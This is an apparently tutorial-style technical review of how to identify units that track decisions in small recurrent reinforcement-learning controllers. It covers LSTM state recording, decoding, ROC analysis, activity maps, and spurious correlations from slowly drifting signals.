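# Locating the units that track a decision in small recurrent neural controllers

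## What small recurrent controllers are and what it means for a unit to track a decision

A neural controller is a network that turns an agent's sensory inputs into actions. At each time step it takes in a list of numbers (such as the angle of a joint, the brightness of a patch of screen, or a cue to start) and outputs an action or a probability for each possible action. The network is made of units, each with a single activity value at each step, and weights, which set how strongly one unit affects another. In a recurrent network, the activity at one step feeds into the next, which gives the controller a memory. "Small" means roughly a hundred to a few hundred units, few enough to record all of them at every step.

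Engineers have built recurrent controllers for two-legged walking, four-legged robots on rough ground and robot hands. Yet *From Data-Fitting to Discovery* (2023) found very little work connecting the activity inside such controllers with the behaviour they produce. Neuroscientists train small recurrent networks because the networks can do the same tasks as laboratory animals and the researcher has access to every unit and weight. Both groups ask which units track the agent's decision and whether those units help to make it.

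### How the network carries memory

The simplest recurrent network updates all its units with one equation:

h(t) = f(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b)

Here h(t) is the list of unit activities at step t, and x(t) is the input at that step. W holds the recurrent weights. Its entry in row i and column j sets how strongly unit j's activity at the previous step contributes to unit i now. U holds the weights from the inputs to the units, and b holds a constant bias for each unit. f is a nonlinear function applied to the resulting sum. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues, 2025) used this equation without the bias term for a network of 250 units and seven inputs, so W had 62,500 entries and U had 1,750.

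A single unit is enough to show where the memory comes from. Suppose f leaves the sum unchanged, the input weight is 1, and the unit feeds back to itself with weight 1. Inputs of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4 then take its activity to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, which is a running total. If the self-weight is 0.9 instead, earlier inputs fade, and only about 14% of the first input remains at step 20.

After training, the weights usually stay fixed, so the network carries information from one step to the next only in its activity. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, demonstrates this with a recurrent agent that plays two slot machines whose odds change between episodes. The agent's weights do not change within an episode, but it still tries both machines and settles on the better one, because it receives its last action and reward as inputs and keeps a record of them in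 its activity.

Many controllers use a more elaborate unit, the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM unit has an internal store, called the cell state, and three gates. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at every step from the current input and the previous step's activity. The forget gate multiplies the old contents of the store, the input gate multiplies the new content being added, and the output gate multiplies what the rest of the network receives. A unit with its forget gate at 1 and its input gate at 0 keeps its contents unchanged even when distracting input arrives. Setting the forget gate to 0 erases the old contents. Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, used a layer of 128 LSTM units. Because an LSTM unit can store evidence in its cell state while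 its output is near zero, researchers have to say which of the two values a recording shows.

### Training by reward: the actor and the critic

Earlier recurrent models of laboratory decision tasks mostly learned by supervision, in which an algorithm reduced the gap between the network's output and the output the trainer specified. Song, Yang and Wang (2017), in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, trained theirs from reward alone. Their basic task imitates one that monkeys perform. The monkey watches a cloud of dots, some fraction of which drift together to the left or right, and reports the direction with an eye movement. The lower this fraction, called the coherence, the harder the trial. In the simulated version, the agent received two noisy numbers in place of the dots, one as evidence for left and one for right, along with a cue to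 keep fixating. Every 10 milliseconds of simulated time, it chose to fixate, go left or go right. The reward was +1 for a correct choice after the cue went out, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for breaking fixation early.

Song and colleagues used two recurrent networks of 100 units each. The decision network is the actor. Its output is the policy, the rule that gives each action its probability. Weighted sums of the unit activities produce a score for each action, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The value network is the critic. It receives the actor's activity and the chosen actions, and it outputs one number, the reward it predicts for the rest of the trial. After each batch of trials the learning rule, called REINFORCE, changes the actor's weights in proportion to

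Σ over t of [gradient of log π(a(t))] × [reward from step t onward − critic's prediction]

where π(a(t)) is the probability that the policy gave to the action taken. The gradient is the direction in weight space that makes this action more likely. If the critic predicted 0.6 and the agent earned 1, the difference is +0.4 and the action becomes more probable; if the agent earned 0, the difference is −0.6 and the action becomes less probable.

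Starting from random weights, the networks reached their target performance in about 7,000 trials. The critic is used only during training, which can work without it but is much less reliable. When Song and colleagues sorted the activity of the actor's units by coherence, they found units whose activity ramped up or down during the stimulus at a rate that depended on the evidence, much as neurons do in monkeys on this task. Training rewarded the agent for its performance without assigning roles to individual units, so finding out which units do what requires examining the trained controller.

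Wispinski and colleagues instead used one LSTM layer for both the actor and the critic, so a unit in that layer may carry information that only the critic uses.

### Four things that "this unit tracks the decision" can mean

Someone who reports that a unit tracks the decision may be making any of four claims:

1. Correlation: the unit's average activity differs between trials on which the agent goes left and trials on which it goes right.
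2. Decoding: a simple model, fitted to some trials, predicts the choice on other trials from the activity.
3. Intervention: changing the activity changes the choice.
4. Mechanism: the researcher can say how the network computes the activity and how the output reads it.

A made-up controller for the dot task shows how much these differ. At each of 20 steps it receives one noisy number, positive for rightward motion, and then it must go left or right. One unit, the accumulator, adds up the numbers. A second unit, the relay, passes the accumulator's value to the outputs, so that the score for "right" exceeds the score for "left" by four times the relay's activity. If the relay's activity is 0.5 when the controller chooses, softmax gives "right" a probability of 88%.

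A controller might also contain a faint unit, which is mostly noise with a trace of the accumulator mixed in. In this example, its activity averages 0.52 before rightward choices and 0.48 before leftward ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 1,000 trials of each kind, that difference is more than four times its standard error, so the correlation is hardly in doubt. But anyone guessing a single choice from this unit will be right only about 54% of the time. Any real correlation gives a decoder some advantage over chance, so the gap between correlation and decoding is one of degree, but here it is wide, and pooling units can hide it. A decoder using a hundred faint units with independent noise would be right about 84% of the time, but that figure is a poor guide to any one of them.

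The dot-motion agents of Wispinski and colleagues provide good correlational and decoding evidence. In 72.9% of the LSTM units, activity built up at a rate that depended on motion coherence, and a decoder reading the whole layer predicted the agent's choices. The paper's ablations removed the recurrence, or the noise in the dots, before training rather than silencing units in a trained agent, so they don't establish whether any particular unit plays a causal role.

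It is just as easy to build a controller with a unit whose activity predicts the choice but doesn't affect it. One example is a copy unit that repeats the accumulator's value one step late and has no path to the outputs. A decoder predicts the choice from the copy nearly as well as from the accumulator. Setting the accumulator to zero throughout the trial lowers the probability of "right" from 88% to 50%, while setting the copy to zero doesn't change it. A unit whose output goes only to the critic would behave the same way.

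Neuroscientists have long worried that activity can correlate with a choice without helping to make it. *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex* points out that such activity turns up in many brain regions, and that it most often correlates with whether the animal will move at all, not with which action it will pick. Kononov and colleagues found groups of units that carry information about the evidence for one option or the other, but left interventions on the running network to future work.

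The clearest data from artificial controllers come from *How Do You Act?* (Meyes, Schneider and Meisen, 2020), which compared each unit's correlation with the action against the damage done by silencing blocks of units. Correlation was a poor guide to importance, though the results are suggestive at most because the networks had no recurrence and the study trained only one agent per task. Silencing 30% of the first layer did not affect an agent balancing a pole on a cart, and in two harder tasks some silencings even raised the score. When the agent had to swing the pole up first, the networks that scored best tended to have units only loosely correlated with the action, but this relation was reversed when the agent had to swing up a pendulum without a cart.

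A unit can also affect the choice without correlating with it. Suppose a unit holds the value 1 on every trial and adds 4 to the score for "right", while a bias in the output subtracts 4. The unit's activity correlates with nothing, and no decoder can use it. But silencing it makes an agent that would have gone right 88% of the time do so only 12% of the time. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* treats a correlation between a neuron and the choice as a weak test, and as the minimum that justifies looking further. That is sensible where each recording is expensive. In a controller, silencing every unit in turn takes little compute, and requiring a correlation first would rule out the constant unit before it was tested. Still, it would be odd to say that this unit tracks the decision, because its activity carries no information about the choice. The phrase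 ought to require a correlation as well as an effect.

The last claim is about mechanism. The accumulator and the relay both correlate with the choice, both support a decoder, and silencing either one throughout the trial leaves the agent guessing, but only the accumulator adds up evidence. This can be seen in the weights, since the accumulator has an input weight and feeds back to itself, while the relay does neither. Knowing the mechanism also lets us predict what happens if a unit is silenced for a single step halfway through the trial, which the other three claims do not. Silencing the accumulator makes the agent lose the first half of the evidence, while silencing the relay doesn't affect the choice.

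*A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports an experiment designed to test a mechanism in the brain by injecting a silencing drug into one side of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure involved in eye movements. If this structure detects when the accumulated evidence has reached a threshold, silencing one side should act like raising the threshold for one of the two targets without changing the other. In the fitted model, the threshold for the affected target rose by 31.9%. Showing only that the injections changed choices would have been consistent with many other explanations.

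### Why few units do not guarantee an easy reading

Reading the weights and watching the activity is sometimes enough to understand a controller with only a hundred or so units, but three properties of recurrent controllers make this harder.

Feedback makes causation circular, so if two units excite each other, the activity of each is both a cause and a result of the other's. A recording shows only that their activity rises together. Tracing influence through the weights quickly becomes unwieldy, because in a fully connected network of 250 units, one unit can affect another three steps later by 62,500 routes. A unit may also receive a choice signal from other units after their activity has already determined the choice. The same difficulty arises in animals, and *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* describes an experiment that measured choice-related signals in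 monkeys before and after local inactivation to separate the causal part from the rest.

Units also respond to several variables at once, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. Song and colleagues trained one network to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue, and single units in it responded to combinations of motion, colour, cue and choice. Silencing such a unit disturbs all of these signals, so if the choice changes, we can't tell which signal was responsible.

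*Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (2018) describes a very small controller modelled on the circuit a worm uses to withdraw from a tap, and retrained to park a small rover. Some of its units switched between positive and negative correlation with the output during the manoeuvre, so a single correlation computed over the whole drive would have misdescribed them. In the related *Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018), two command neurons, which switch the agent between whole patterns of behaviour, kept their roles after training but were no longer clean opposites.

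The agent's actions determine what it senses next. This hardly matters in the simplest dot task, where choosing ends the trial. But Wispinski and colleagues also trained agents to answer by moving a simulated arm to one of two targets. These agents received as inputs their previous action, their joint angles and velocities, and the distance from fingertip to each target. Once the arm starts to move left, any unit driven by arm position will predict a leftward choice, whether or not it helped start the movement. Some agents also use their own movements as memory, for example by drifting towards the favoured side while they wait. The agent's position then stores part of the decision, and no unit needs to hold that part.

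## Choosing the task and measuring which units follow the decision

The best task for a first analysis keeps the agent still until it answers, because an agent that can move while it is deciding may store part of its decision in its position. The dot-motion task does this when the agent answers with a single action instead of steering an arm. The task also presents evidence gradually, at a strength the experimenter sets, so we can compare a unit's activity with what the agent has seen so far.

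It also helps if the evidence can change direction within a trial. If it always points the same way, the agent's leaning halfway through is usually its final answer, so a unit that tracks one will seem to track the other. Boyd-Meredith, Piet and colleagues (2022), in *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields*, gave rats a task with changing evidence. Reversals in the firing of neurons in a frontal area matched the changes of mind predicted by a model fitted only to the rats' behaviour.

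With the task chosen, the work goes in this order:

1. Write down the mechanisms that could solve the task, and what each predicts for behaviour and for unit activity.
2. Check which of them the agent's behaviour rules out.
3. Freeze the weights and run many trials.
4. Record every unit at every step.
5. Line up the recordings with the start of the stimulus, and then again with the response.
6. Score how each unit's activity varies with the evidence and with the choice.

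### Rival mechanisms and what behaviour can rule out

*Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making* (Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues, 2020) compares three mechanisms for judging noisy evidence. An integrator adds up the samples and answers when the total reaches a bound or the stimulus ends. An extrema detector checks samples one at a time, discards those below a threshold, and answers based on the first that exceeds it. A snapshot agent uses one sample from a random moment in the trial. The extrema detector and the snapshot agent guess if the stimulus ends before they get a sample they can use.

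An integrator needs activity that keeps changing as evidence comes in, while an extrema detector can work with units that follow the current sample and a readout that switches when the sample is large. A "ramping" unit would therefore be an important part of an integrator but hard to explain in an extrema detector. We study behaviour first to learn which kinds of unit are worth looking for.

Suppose each sample of evidence has a mean of 0.5 in favour of the correct side and a standard deviation of 1. An agent that uses one sample is right whenever that sample is above zero, which happens 69% of the time. If it adds up nine independent samples, the total has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 3, and the agent is right 93% of the time. So an agent that scores 93% must be using more than one sample.

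An accurate agent could still be an extrema detector. With a threshold of 2, a sample triggers the correct answer with probability 6.7% and the wrong one with probability 0.6%, so about 91% of the answers are correct, though the agent has to wait about 14 samples on average. If the stimulus stops after nine samples, the best fixed threshold gets only about 83% of answers right. High accuracy is therefore evidence against extrema detection only if we also know how long the agent had to answer.

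The comparison is even harder in animals and people. Stine and colleagues simulated an integrator, an extrema detector and a snapshot agent with a one-second stimulus and got nearly the same accuracy curves. All three also appeared to weight early and late evidence equally, the snapshot agent because it sampled at a random time, early on some trials and late on others. When the stimulus length varied, the extrema detector and the snapshot agent improved with longer stimuli, as an integrator does, but only because they guessed less often. When the agent could answer at any time, the extrema detector was slower on weak stimuli, which researchers often take as a sign of integration.

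This mimicry is possible when we don't know how clearly the subject perceives each sample or how long sensing and moving take. To fit the first of their six human subjects, Stine and colleagues needed a signal-to-noise parameter of 103.3 for extrema detection and 15.7 for integration. Extrema detection also typically needs a sensing and movement delay 50 to 150 milliseconds longer than integration does. They constrained the signal-to-noise parameter by requiring one value to explain both the trials the subject ended and the trials the experimenter ended. They measured the delay by showing unambiguous motion and telling subjects to respond as fast as possible. Extrema detection then failed at least one test in every subject, while integration had clear support in three of the six.

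With a controller, we have the exact stimulus and can calculate how much evidence it contains. A simulated agent also has no motor delay unless somebody builds one in. Because we can measure both quantities, we have much less room to adjust a rival model to fit the data.

We can also design stimuli for which the rival strategies predict different choices. In *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions*, Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues (2023) used experiments in which the evidence comes in separate samples of varying strength. They selected trials on which the largest sample and the total favored opposite choices. For example, six samples of +0.5 and one of −2 add up to +1, so an integrator chooses right, while an extrema detector with a threshold of 1.5 chooses left. Only 2.6% of one monkey's trials and 5.5% of another's were of this kind, but both animals followed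 the total more often than the largest sample. We can generate thousands of these trials for a controller.

Hyafil and colleagues also split each stimulus into an early and a late part. If the early part strongly favours right and the late part is neutral, an integrator almost always goes right. An agent that uses only one of the two parts, picked at random, goes right 75% of the time. The choices of two monkeys, nine people and five rats looked much more like integration, though one monkey's fit was less clean. They also tested whether large samples had a disproportionate effect, but this did not separate the rival models, because the fitted extrema detector had so much sensory noise that it produced the same straight line as an integrator. Each proposed test is therefore worth running on simulated versions of every rival before running it on the agent.

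### The dot-motion agents

Wispinski and colleagues trained their agents on the raw pixels of 55-by-55 images, each containing seven dots. On every frame, each dot either moved in the trial's direction, with a probability equal to the coherence, or jumped to a random place. Coherence took seven values from 0% to 100%. The agent received the latest four frames and applied 64 small pattern-detecting filters across them. Summing each filter's response over the whole image gave 64 numbers, the activities of the "convolutional units". The 128 LSTM units received these activities along with the previous action, the previous reward and signals for whether the task was on. Further layers connected the LSTM units to the actor and the critic.

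At each step, the agent could go left, go right or wait. It earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For answering outside the stimulus period, the methods section lists a reward of 0.1 but a figure caption lists a penalty of 0.1, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to work out which is right. Wispinski and colleagues trained ten agents from different seeds for each version of the task, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy can change in one update.

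To estimate how accurate a decision could be from a single time step, Wispinski and colleagues built a model by hand with ideal filters for leftward and rightward motion. It was right 80.3% of the time from one step of motion, 86.2% from two and 89.1% from three. The trained agents averaged 93.3%, and the researchers concluded that the agents were combining several samples.

That conclusion doesn't follow from accuracy alone, because nine agents without recurrence finished well above 80.3%. These agents had an ordinary layer in place of the LSTM, so their only memory was the four frames in each input and the previous action and reward. They learned faster than the recurrent agents, and their accuracy and response times varied with coherence in much the same way. They could exceed the 80.3% ceiling because it applies to an agent that must answer on an arbitrary step. An agent that can wait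 can skip weak samples and answer on a strong one, which is about the best a policy without memory can do.

Another nine agents trained only on 100% coherence averaged no better than the one-step ceiling when tested with noise. One step had always been enough during training, so learning to accumulate evidence had no benefit. Studying accumulation requires training the agent on a task that rewards it.

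Both changes came before training, and neither the main text nor the supplement reports silencing single units, so the evidence about the units is all correlational. Behaviour ruled out neither integration nor extrema detection, so deciding between them depends heavily on how good that evidence is.

### Recording the frozen network

Freezing the weights keeps a unit's tuning from changing during the measurement. Wispinski and colleagues then ran 500 trials for each combination of coherence and direction, with the agent always taking its most probable action. The LSTM started every trial with its stored values at zero, so nothing carried over from the previous trial. Some of their agents ran at 180 steps per second, with three network updates for every new frame of dots, to show activity in finer detail.

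For a simple recurrent unit, there is one activity to save. For an LSTM unit, there are several:

c(t) = f(t) c(t−1) + i(t) g(t)

h(t) = o(t) tanh(c(t))

Here c is the cell state, g is the new content, and f, i and o are the forget, input and output gates. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The rest of the network receives the hidden state h.

The choice between cell state and hidden state can change the conclusion. If the cell state stays at 2 throughout a trial while the output gate opens from 0.1 to 0.9, the hidden state rises from 0.10 to 0.87, which looks like accumulation even though the cell state is constant. If the cell state instead grows from 3 to 6 with the output gate fully open, the hidden state stays within 1% of its maximum, so the unit seems to have stopped accumulating while its cell state is still growing.

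It is safest to save everything: the hidden state, the cell state, the three gates, the new content, the input frames, the action probabilities and the critic's output. For 128 LSTM units and 7,000 trials of 180 steps, the unit recordings take up less than 4 gigabytes. Wispinski and colleagues do not specify which value they mean by the activity of the LSTM layer. They more likely mean the hidden state, because that is what the layer passes on. If so, some of the build-up they report could come from output gates opening.

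### Aligning activity to the stimulus and to the response

Averaging across trials removes noise, but it can also create ramps that don't appear on any single trial. For example, a unit might stay at 0 until the agent responds and then jump to 1. If the responses are spread evenly over steps 5 to 24, and trials are aligned to the start of the stimulus, the unit's average activity climbs steadily from 0 to 1 over those 20 steps. If the same trials are aligned to the response, the average shows one sharp jump.

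An accumulating unit's average activity should change gradually whether trials are aligned to the stimulus or to the response. Late in the trial, the stimulus-aligned average contains only the slow trials, which are mostly the hard ones, so Wispinski and colleagues cut their plots at the median response time. Aligned to the response, their example LSTM unit changed gradually, by an amount that depended on coherence. The example unit from an agent without recurrence did not change until one step before the response, as extrema detection predicts.

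This contrast is the study's best evidence that recurrent agents accumulate and the others don't. A count of how many units behave in each way would make it stronger, because the plots show only example units from representative agents. Wispinski and colleagues also report that some LSTM units seemed to reach a threshold at the response, and that this threshold seemed to fall as the trial went on.

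### Scoring tuning to the evidence

The simplest tuning score is a regression slope. We fit a straight line, activity = a + b × coherence, and test whether b differs from zero. For momentary evidence, we use the unit's activity level at some point in the stimulus. For accumulated evidence, we should instead use the rate at which that level changes.

Two made-up units show the difference. The follower repeats the current evidence, and the accumulator adds it up:

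| Unit | Coherence | Onset | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 20% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Follower | 40% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Accumulator | 20% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Accumulator | 40% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

From onset to step 1, the two units behave identically. From step 1 to step 3, the follower doesn't change, while the accumulator rises twice as fast at the higher coherence as at the lower one.

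Wispinski and colleagues scored their LSTM units on the change in activity from stimulus onset to the first full step of motion. By this measure 72.9% of the units were selective, which shows that most LSTM units respond to motion at a strength that depends on coherence. But a unit that only follows the current motion could score as well as one that accumulates it, so we have to go back to the longer traces to see whether the units add the motion up. This limitation doesn't affect the score for the convolutional units, 75% of which followed momentary motion, because that score was only meant to detect a response to the current input.

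The sign of the slope also matters, because a unit that follows the decision must respond differently to left and right. Wispinski and colleagues ran one regression for leftward motion and one for rightward motion, and counted a unit as selective if either slope was significant. Both were significant in 66.0% of LSTM units. This criterion also counts units whose activity rises with coherence in both directions, and the supplement shows an example. Such a unit carries information about how easy the trial is, but not about which way to go. These units may be useful to the critic, whose predicted reward in the arm-reaching version of the task rose with coherence much as people's confidence does.

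With two independent tests at the 5% level, a unit without any tuning has about a 10% chance of passing at least one and being counted. Slow drifts in activity can also create spurious tuning and need separate controls. Because the coherences are unevenly spaced, with most near zero, the 100% condition alone contributes about two-thirds of the spread on which the slope depends, so the line is worth refitting without that condition.

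A linear fit can also miss real tuning. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* reports that neurons in monkey premotor cortex with very different firing patterns were tuned in different ways to one shared decision variable. A unit whose activity peaks when the agent is undecided and falls off equally on both sides would have a slope of zero against that variable. Plotting the whole tuning curve before fitting a line would reveal this kind of tuning.

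### The area under the ROC curve

Neuroscientists often measure how well a unit's activity distinguishes between choices using the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. This is the probability that the unit is more active on a randomly picked trial ending in a rightward choice than on a randomly picked trial ending in a leftward one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that the activity carries no information about the choice. A value of 1 means that activity is higher on every rightward trial than on any leftward trial, and 0 means the reverse.

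Suppose the stimuli are identical on eight trials, and a unit's activity is 1, 2, 3 and 4 before the left choices and 3, 4, 5 and 6 before the right choices. There are 16 ways to pair a right trial with a left one. A pair scores 1 if activity is higher on the right trial and 0.5 if it is equal on both. The right trials with activity 3, 4, 5 and 6 score 2.5, 3.5, 4 and 4, for a total of 14 out of 16, or 0.875.

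With only eight trials, an area this large could arise by chance. To test this, we can shuffle the choices among the trials and recalculate the area, as *Neural signature of the perceptual decision in the neural population responses* does with 1,000 shuffles. Here there are only 70 possible arrangements, and five of them give an area of at least 0.875, so chance alone would produce a result this large 7% of the time. With thousands of trials, even tiny departures from 0.5 become statistically significant, so the size of the area matters more than its significance.

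The trials being compared must have the same stimulus, because the stimulus affects both the unit's activity and the agent's choice. If a unit is always high for rightward motion and low for leftward motion, whatever the agent chooses, and the agent is correct on 90% of trials, the area under the ROC curve is 0.90 across all trials but 0.5 within either direction.

Researchers deal with this in several ways. *Defining the V5/MT neuronal pool for perceptual decisions* restricts the calculation to ambiguous stimuli and calls the resulting area the choice probability. *Distributed Coding of Evidence Accumulation across the Mouse Brain* calculates an area within each of 12 stimulus conditions and takes a weighted average. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* rescales the activity within each condition before pooling, and uses only conditions with at least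 three choices each way. It also cautions that choice probabilities can misrepresent neurons in which the choice and stimulus signals are separate.

A controller that has no internal noise and always takes the most probable action responds identically whenever it receives the same frames. Trials with the same coherence then end in different choices only because the random dots differed. Sorting these trials by choice also sorts them by the evidence shown, so a unit that merely follows the current motion can have an area above 0.5. If the controller instead draws its action at random from the policy, identical frames can lead to different choices, but the activity before the draw is identical, so the area is exactly 0.5.

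The ROC area can't cleanly separate evidence from choice in a deterministic controller. We can still test whether the latest evidence sample, the running total or the final answer best predicts a unit's activity on each trial. We can calculate all three from the saved frames.

### Reading the decision with a decoder

A decoder combines many units into one estimate. Wispinski and colleagues used logistic regression, which calculates

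D(t) = b + w₁r₁(t) + w₂r₂(t) + … + w₁₂₈r₁₂₈(t)

where each r is a unit's activity, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the weights w and the constant b are chosen to predict the agent's choices as well as possible. D is the decision variable, expressed as the logarithm of the odds of "right" against "left". They fitted the decoder with ten-fold cross-validation, which means fitting it on nine-tenths of the trials and testing it on the rest, ten times over. The baseline was the accuracy of always guessing the agent's favourite side, 50.9% for the agent they examined.

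They fitted the weights only on the step at which the agent responded and applied them unchanged to every other step. With fixed weights, D changes only when activity changes. Refitting at each step would show when a choice becomes predictable, but a change in D could then come from the new weights. *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* describes a related safeguard, in which a decoder trained on trials with one viable target was applied to free-choice trials and revealed rapid choices, apparent changes of mind and moments of indecision.

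In the dot-motion agents, a change of mind means that D favours one side for a while before the agent chooses the other. At the start of the motion, D already averaged 2.2, which is odds of nine to one for "right" before the agent had seen anything. Wispinski and colleagues therefore measured from 2.2 rather than from zero. To count a change of mind, they required D to stay at least 10 units from 2.2, on the side the agent did not choose, for at least four steps in a row.

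On trials that ended with a leftward choice, D had to have exceeded 12.2. Taken literally, that means odds of about 200,000 to 1 for the choice the agent didn't make. The odds are meaningful only at the response step, where the decoder learned them. Earlier in the trial, D is better treated as a position on a scale than as a degree of confidence.

By this criterion, the agents changed their minds more often on harder trials, and more of the changes were from a wrong choice to a correct one than the reverse. We would expect the first result if the agents were weighing evidence as it came in. The second result is weaker than it looks, because the agents are right on about 93% of trials. Even if D jumped at random, most of the jumps would occur on trials that ended correctly and would count as corrections. It would be fairer to compare the fraction of correct trials that contained a change of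 mind with the fraction of errors that did, at each coherence.

The decoder's weights don't rank the units by importance. If two units carry the same signal, the fit can split the weight between them in many ways without changing the predictions.

### Activity maps and decision trees

Outside laboratory tasks, there may be no obvious variable like coherence to test. A good place to start is an activity map, which divides the states the agent visits into small regions and shows a unit's mean activity in each. For a self-driving controller, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, mapped a unit's activity against the car's distance from the centre of the lane and the error in its heading. The unit made finer distinctions when the car was right of centre. Such maps are unreliable in regions the agent seldom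 visits. They can also hide memory, since a unit that is at +1 when the car enters a region from the left and −1 when it enters from the right may average zero there.

Maps become hard to read with more than two variables. Earlier work on controllers modelled on worm circuits, including *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, relied on plotting the units' activity over time and interpreting it by eye. Wang and colleagues automated the interpretation by fitting a decision tree to each unit. The tree predicts the unit's activity from the state of the world through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a pendulum's angle is below some value. Each path through the tree is a rule describing situations in which the unit behaves similarly.

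They then scored each network on three things: how little a unit's activity varies within one rule, how much more information the most informative unit carries about a rule than the second most informative, and how far each unit specialises in a single rule. The second score, the mutual information gap, separated the driving controllers most clearly. It was 0.39 for a network with a worm-inspired layout and between 0.14 and 0.20 for five other designs, including an LSTM. The LSTM scored slightly higher than the worm-inspired network on specialisation.

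The driving controllers learned by imitating about 200,000 recorded pairs of images and controls, so they are not evidence about training by reward. However, the worm-inspired network also did well when trained with PPO on a pendulum and a simulated running robot. Wang and colleagues argue that the mutual information gap reflects how easily people could understand a network, because it correlated with smaller and simpler trees. But in the driving task, the rank correlation was at most 0.77 across six designs, which isn't significant at the 5% level, and they didn't ask people to interpret the trees. The rules also apply to one time step at a time, so a rule about where the car is now can't describe a unit that stores which way the car turned earlier.

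Later work either keeps one tree per unit or replaces the whole controller with a tree. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fits a tree to each unit of a network trained on the board game Othello, turns the paths that lead to high activity into readable rules about the board, and then searches for units that match a given rule. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead fits compact trees to the actions of trained networks in Atari games and robot simulations, and *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) converts a trained actor into a tree and gradually removes branches while checking the agent's performance. Such a tree may summarize the policy well, but because it copies only the actions, it doesn't show which units in the original network produce them.

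## Ruling out false matches between units and decisions

A unit's activity can correlate strongly with an unrelated decision variable, especially when both change slowly. A unit can also match the decision because it follows something else that correlates with the decision, such as the reward the agent expects. Both problems were central to a 2018 challenge in neuroscience to the widely held view that certain neurons represent the values of actions. The tests that came out of that dispute suit artificial controllers even better than animals, because a controller can repeat a task as often as the researcher likes.

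### Why slow signals match by accident

The usual significance test for a correlation assumes that every sample is a fresh piece of information. If a unit changes slowly, ten steps in a row tell us little more than one. Suppose a unit's activity at one step has a correlation of a with its activity at the step before, and some unrelated variable has a correlation of b with its own previous value, with both correlations fading by the same factor at each further step. Over n steps, the correlation we measure between the two has a variance of about

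(1/n) × (1 + ab) / (1 − ab)

If two unrelated signals have autocorrelations that decay as a^k and b^k at lag k, their measured correlation over n steps has a variance of about (1 + ab)/(1 − ab) divided by n. For example, if a leaky unit receives noise and feeds back to itself with weight 0.9, and the decision variable is equally slow, the fraction is about 9.5, so 200 steps carry as much information about the correlation as 21 independent samples. A test that assumes 200 independent samples will call about half of such unrelated pairs significant at the 5% level. If either signal's samples are independent, ab is zero, the variance is 1/n, and the test works even if the other signal is slow.

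With a self-weight of 1, the unit sums its noise without decay, so its activity is a random walk. Collecting more data then makes false matches more likely, because the correlation needed for significance shrinks as the number of steps grows, while the accidental correlation does not.

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten neurons with slowly drifting activity over 200 trials and tried to predict an unrelated, equally slow behaviour from that activity. The standard test found a significant relation in all 1,000 simulations. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a deliberately absurd example in which the neuroscientist Guido Meijer found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

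Recurrent units can produce false matches because of their memory, and the size of the risk depends on when that memory is cleared. The random-dot agents of Wispinski and colleagues started every trial with an empty memory, so trials are independent of each other, but the steps within a trial are not. A recording of 7,000 trials with 180 steps each has 1.26 million rows but only 7,000 independent samples. In an agent like Jensen's, which remembers its earlier choices between slot machines, even successive choices depend on each other, and only whole episodes are independent.

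### Random walks that look like action values

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, examined the evidence that neurons in the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in learning from reward, represent action values. An action value is the reward that an animal expects from one particular action. In the standard model, the animal updates the value of whichever action i it has just chosen:

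Qᵢ(t+1) = Qᵢ(t) + α (R(t) − Qᵢ(t))

R is 1 if the choice earned a reward and 0 if it didn't, and α is the learning rate. The value of the other action stays the same. A softmax rule for two options then gives the probability of choosing action 1:

P₁(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (Q₁(t) − Q₂(t))))

A larger β makes the animal choose the higher-valued action more consistently. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner with α = 0.1, β = 2.5 and both values starting at 0.5. If it first chooses action 1 and gets a reward, Q₁ rises to 0.55 and the probability that it chooses action 1 next time rises from 50% to 53%. Each update keeps 90% of the old value, so action values are slow signals too.

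The learner went through four blocks of trials in random order. The chances of reward for actions 1 and 2 were 10% and 50% in one block, and 90% and 50% in another. The other two blocks used the same pairs with the actions swapped. A block ended once the learner had picked the better action more than 14 times in 20 consecutive trials. A session lasted 174 trials on average.

To find action-value neurons, researchers usually fit

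spike count = b₀ + b₁Q₁ + b₂Q₂

Researchers can't observe an animal's action values, so they estimate α and β from its choices and then calculate Q₁ and Q₂ from the record of choices and rewards. They call a neuron an action-value neuron if exactly one of b₁ and b₂ differs significantly from zero. If both do, they say the neuron represents the overall value of the situation when the signs are the same, or the policy when the signs are opposite.

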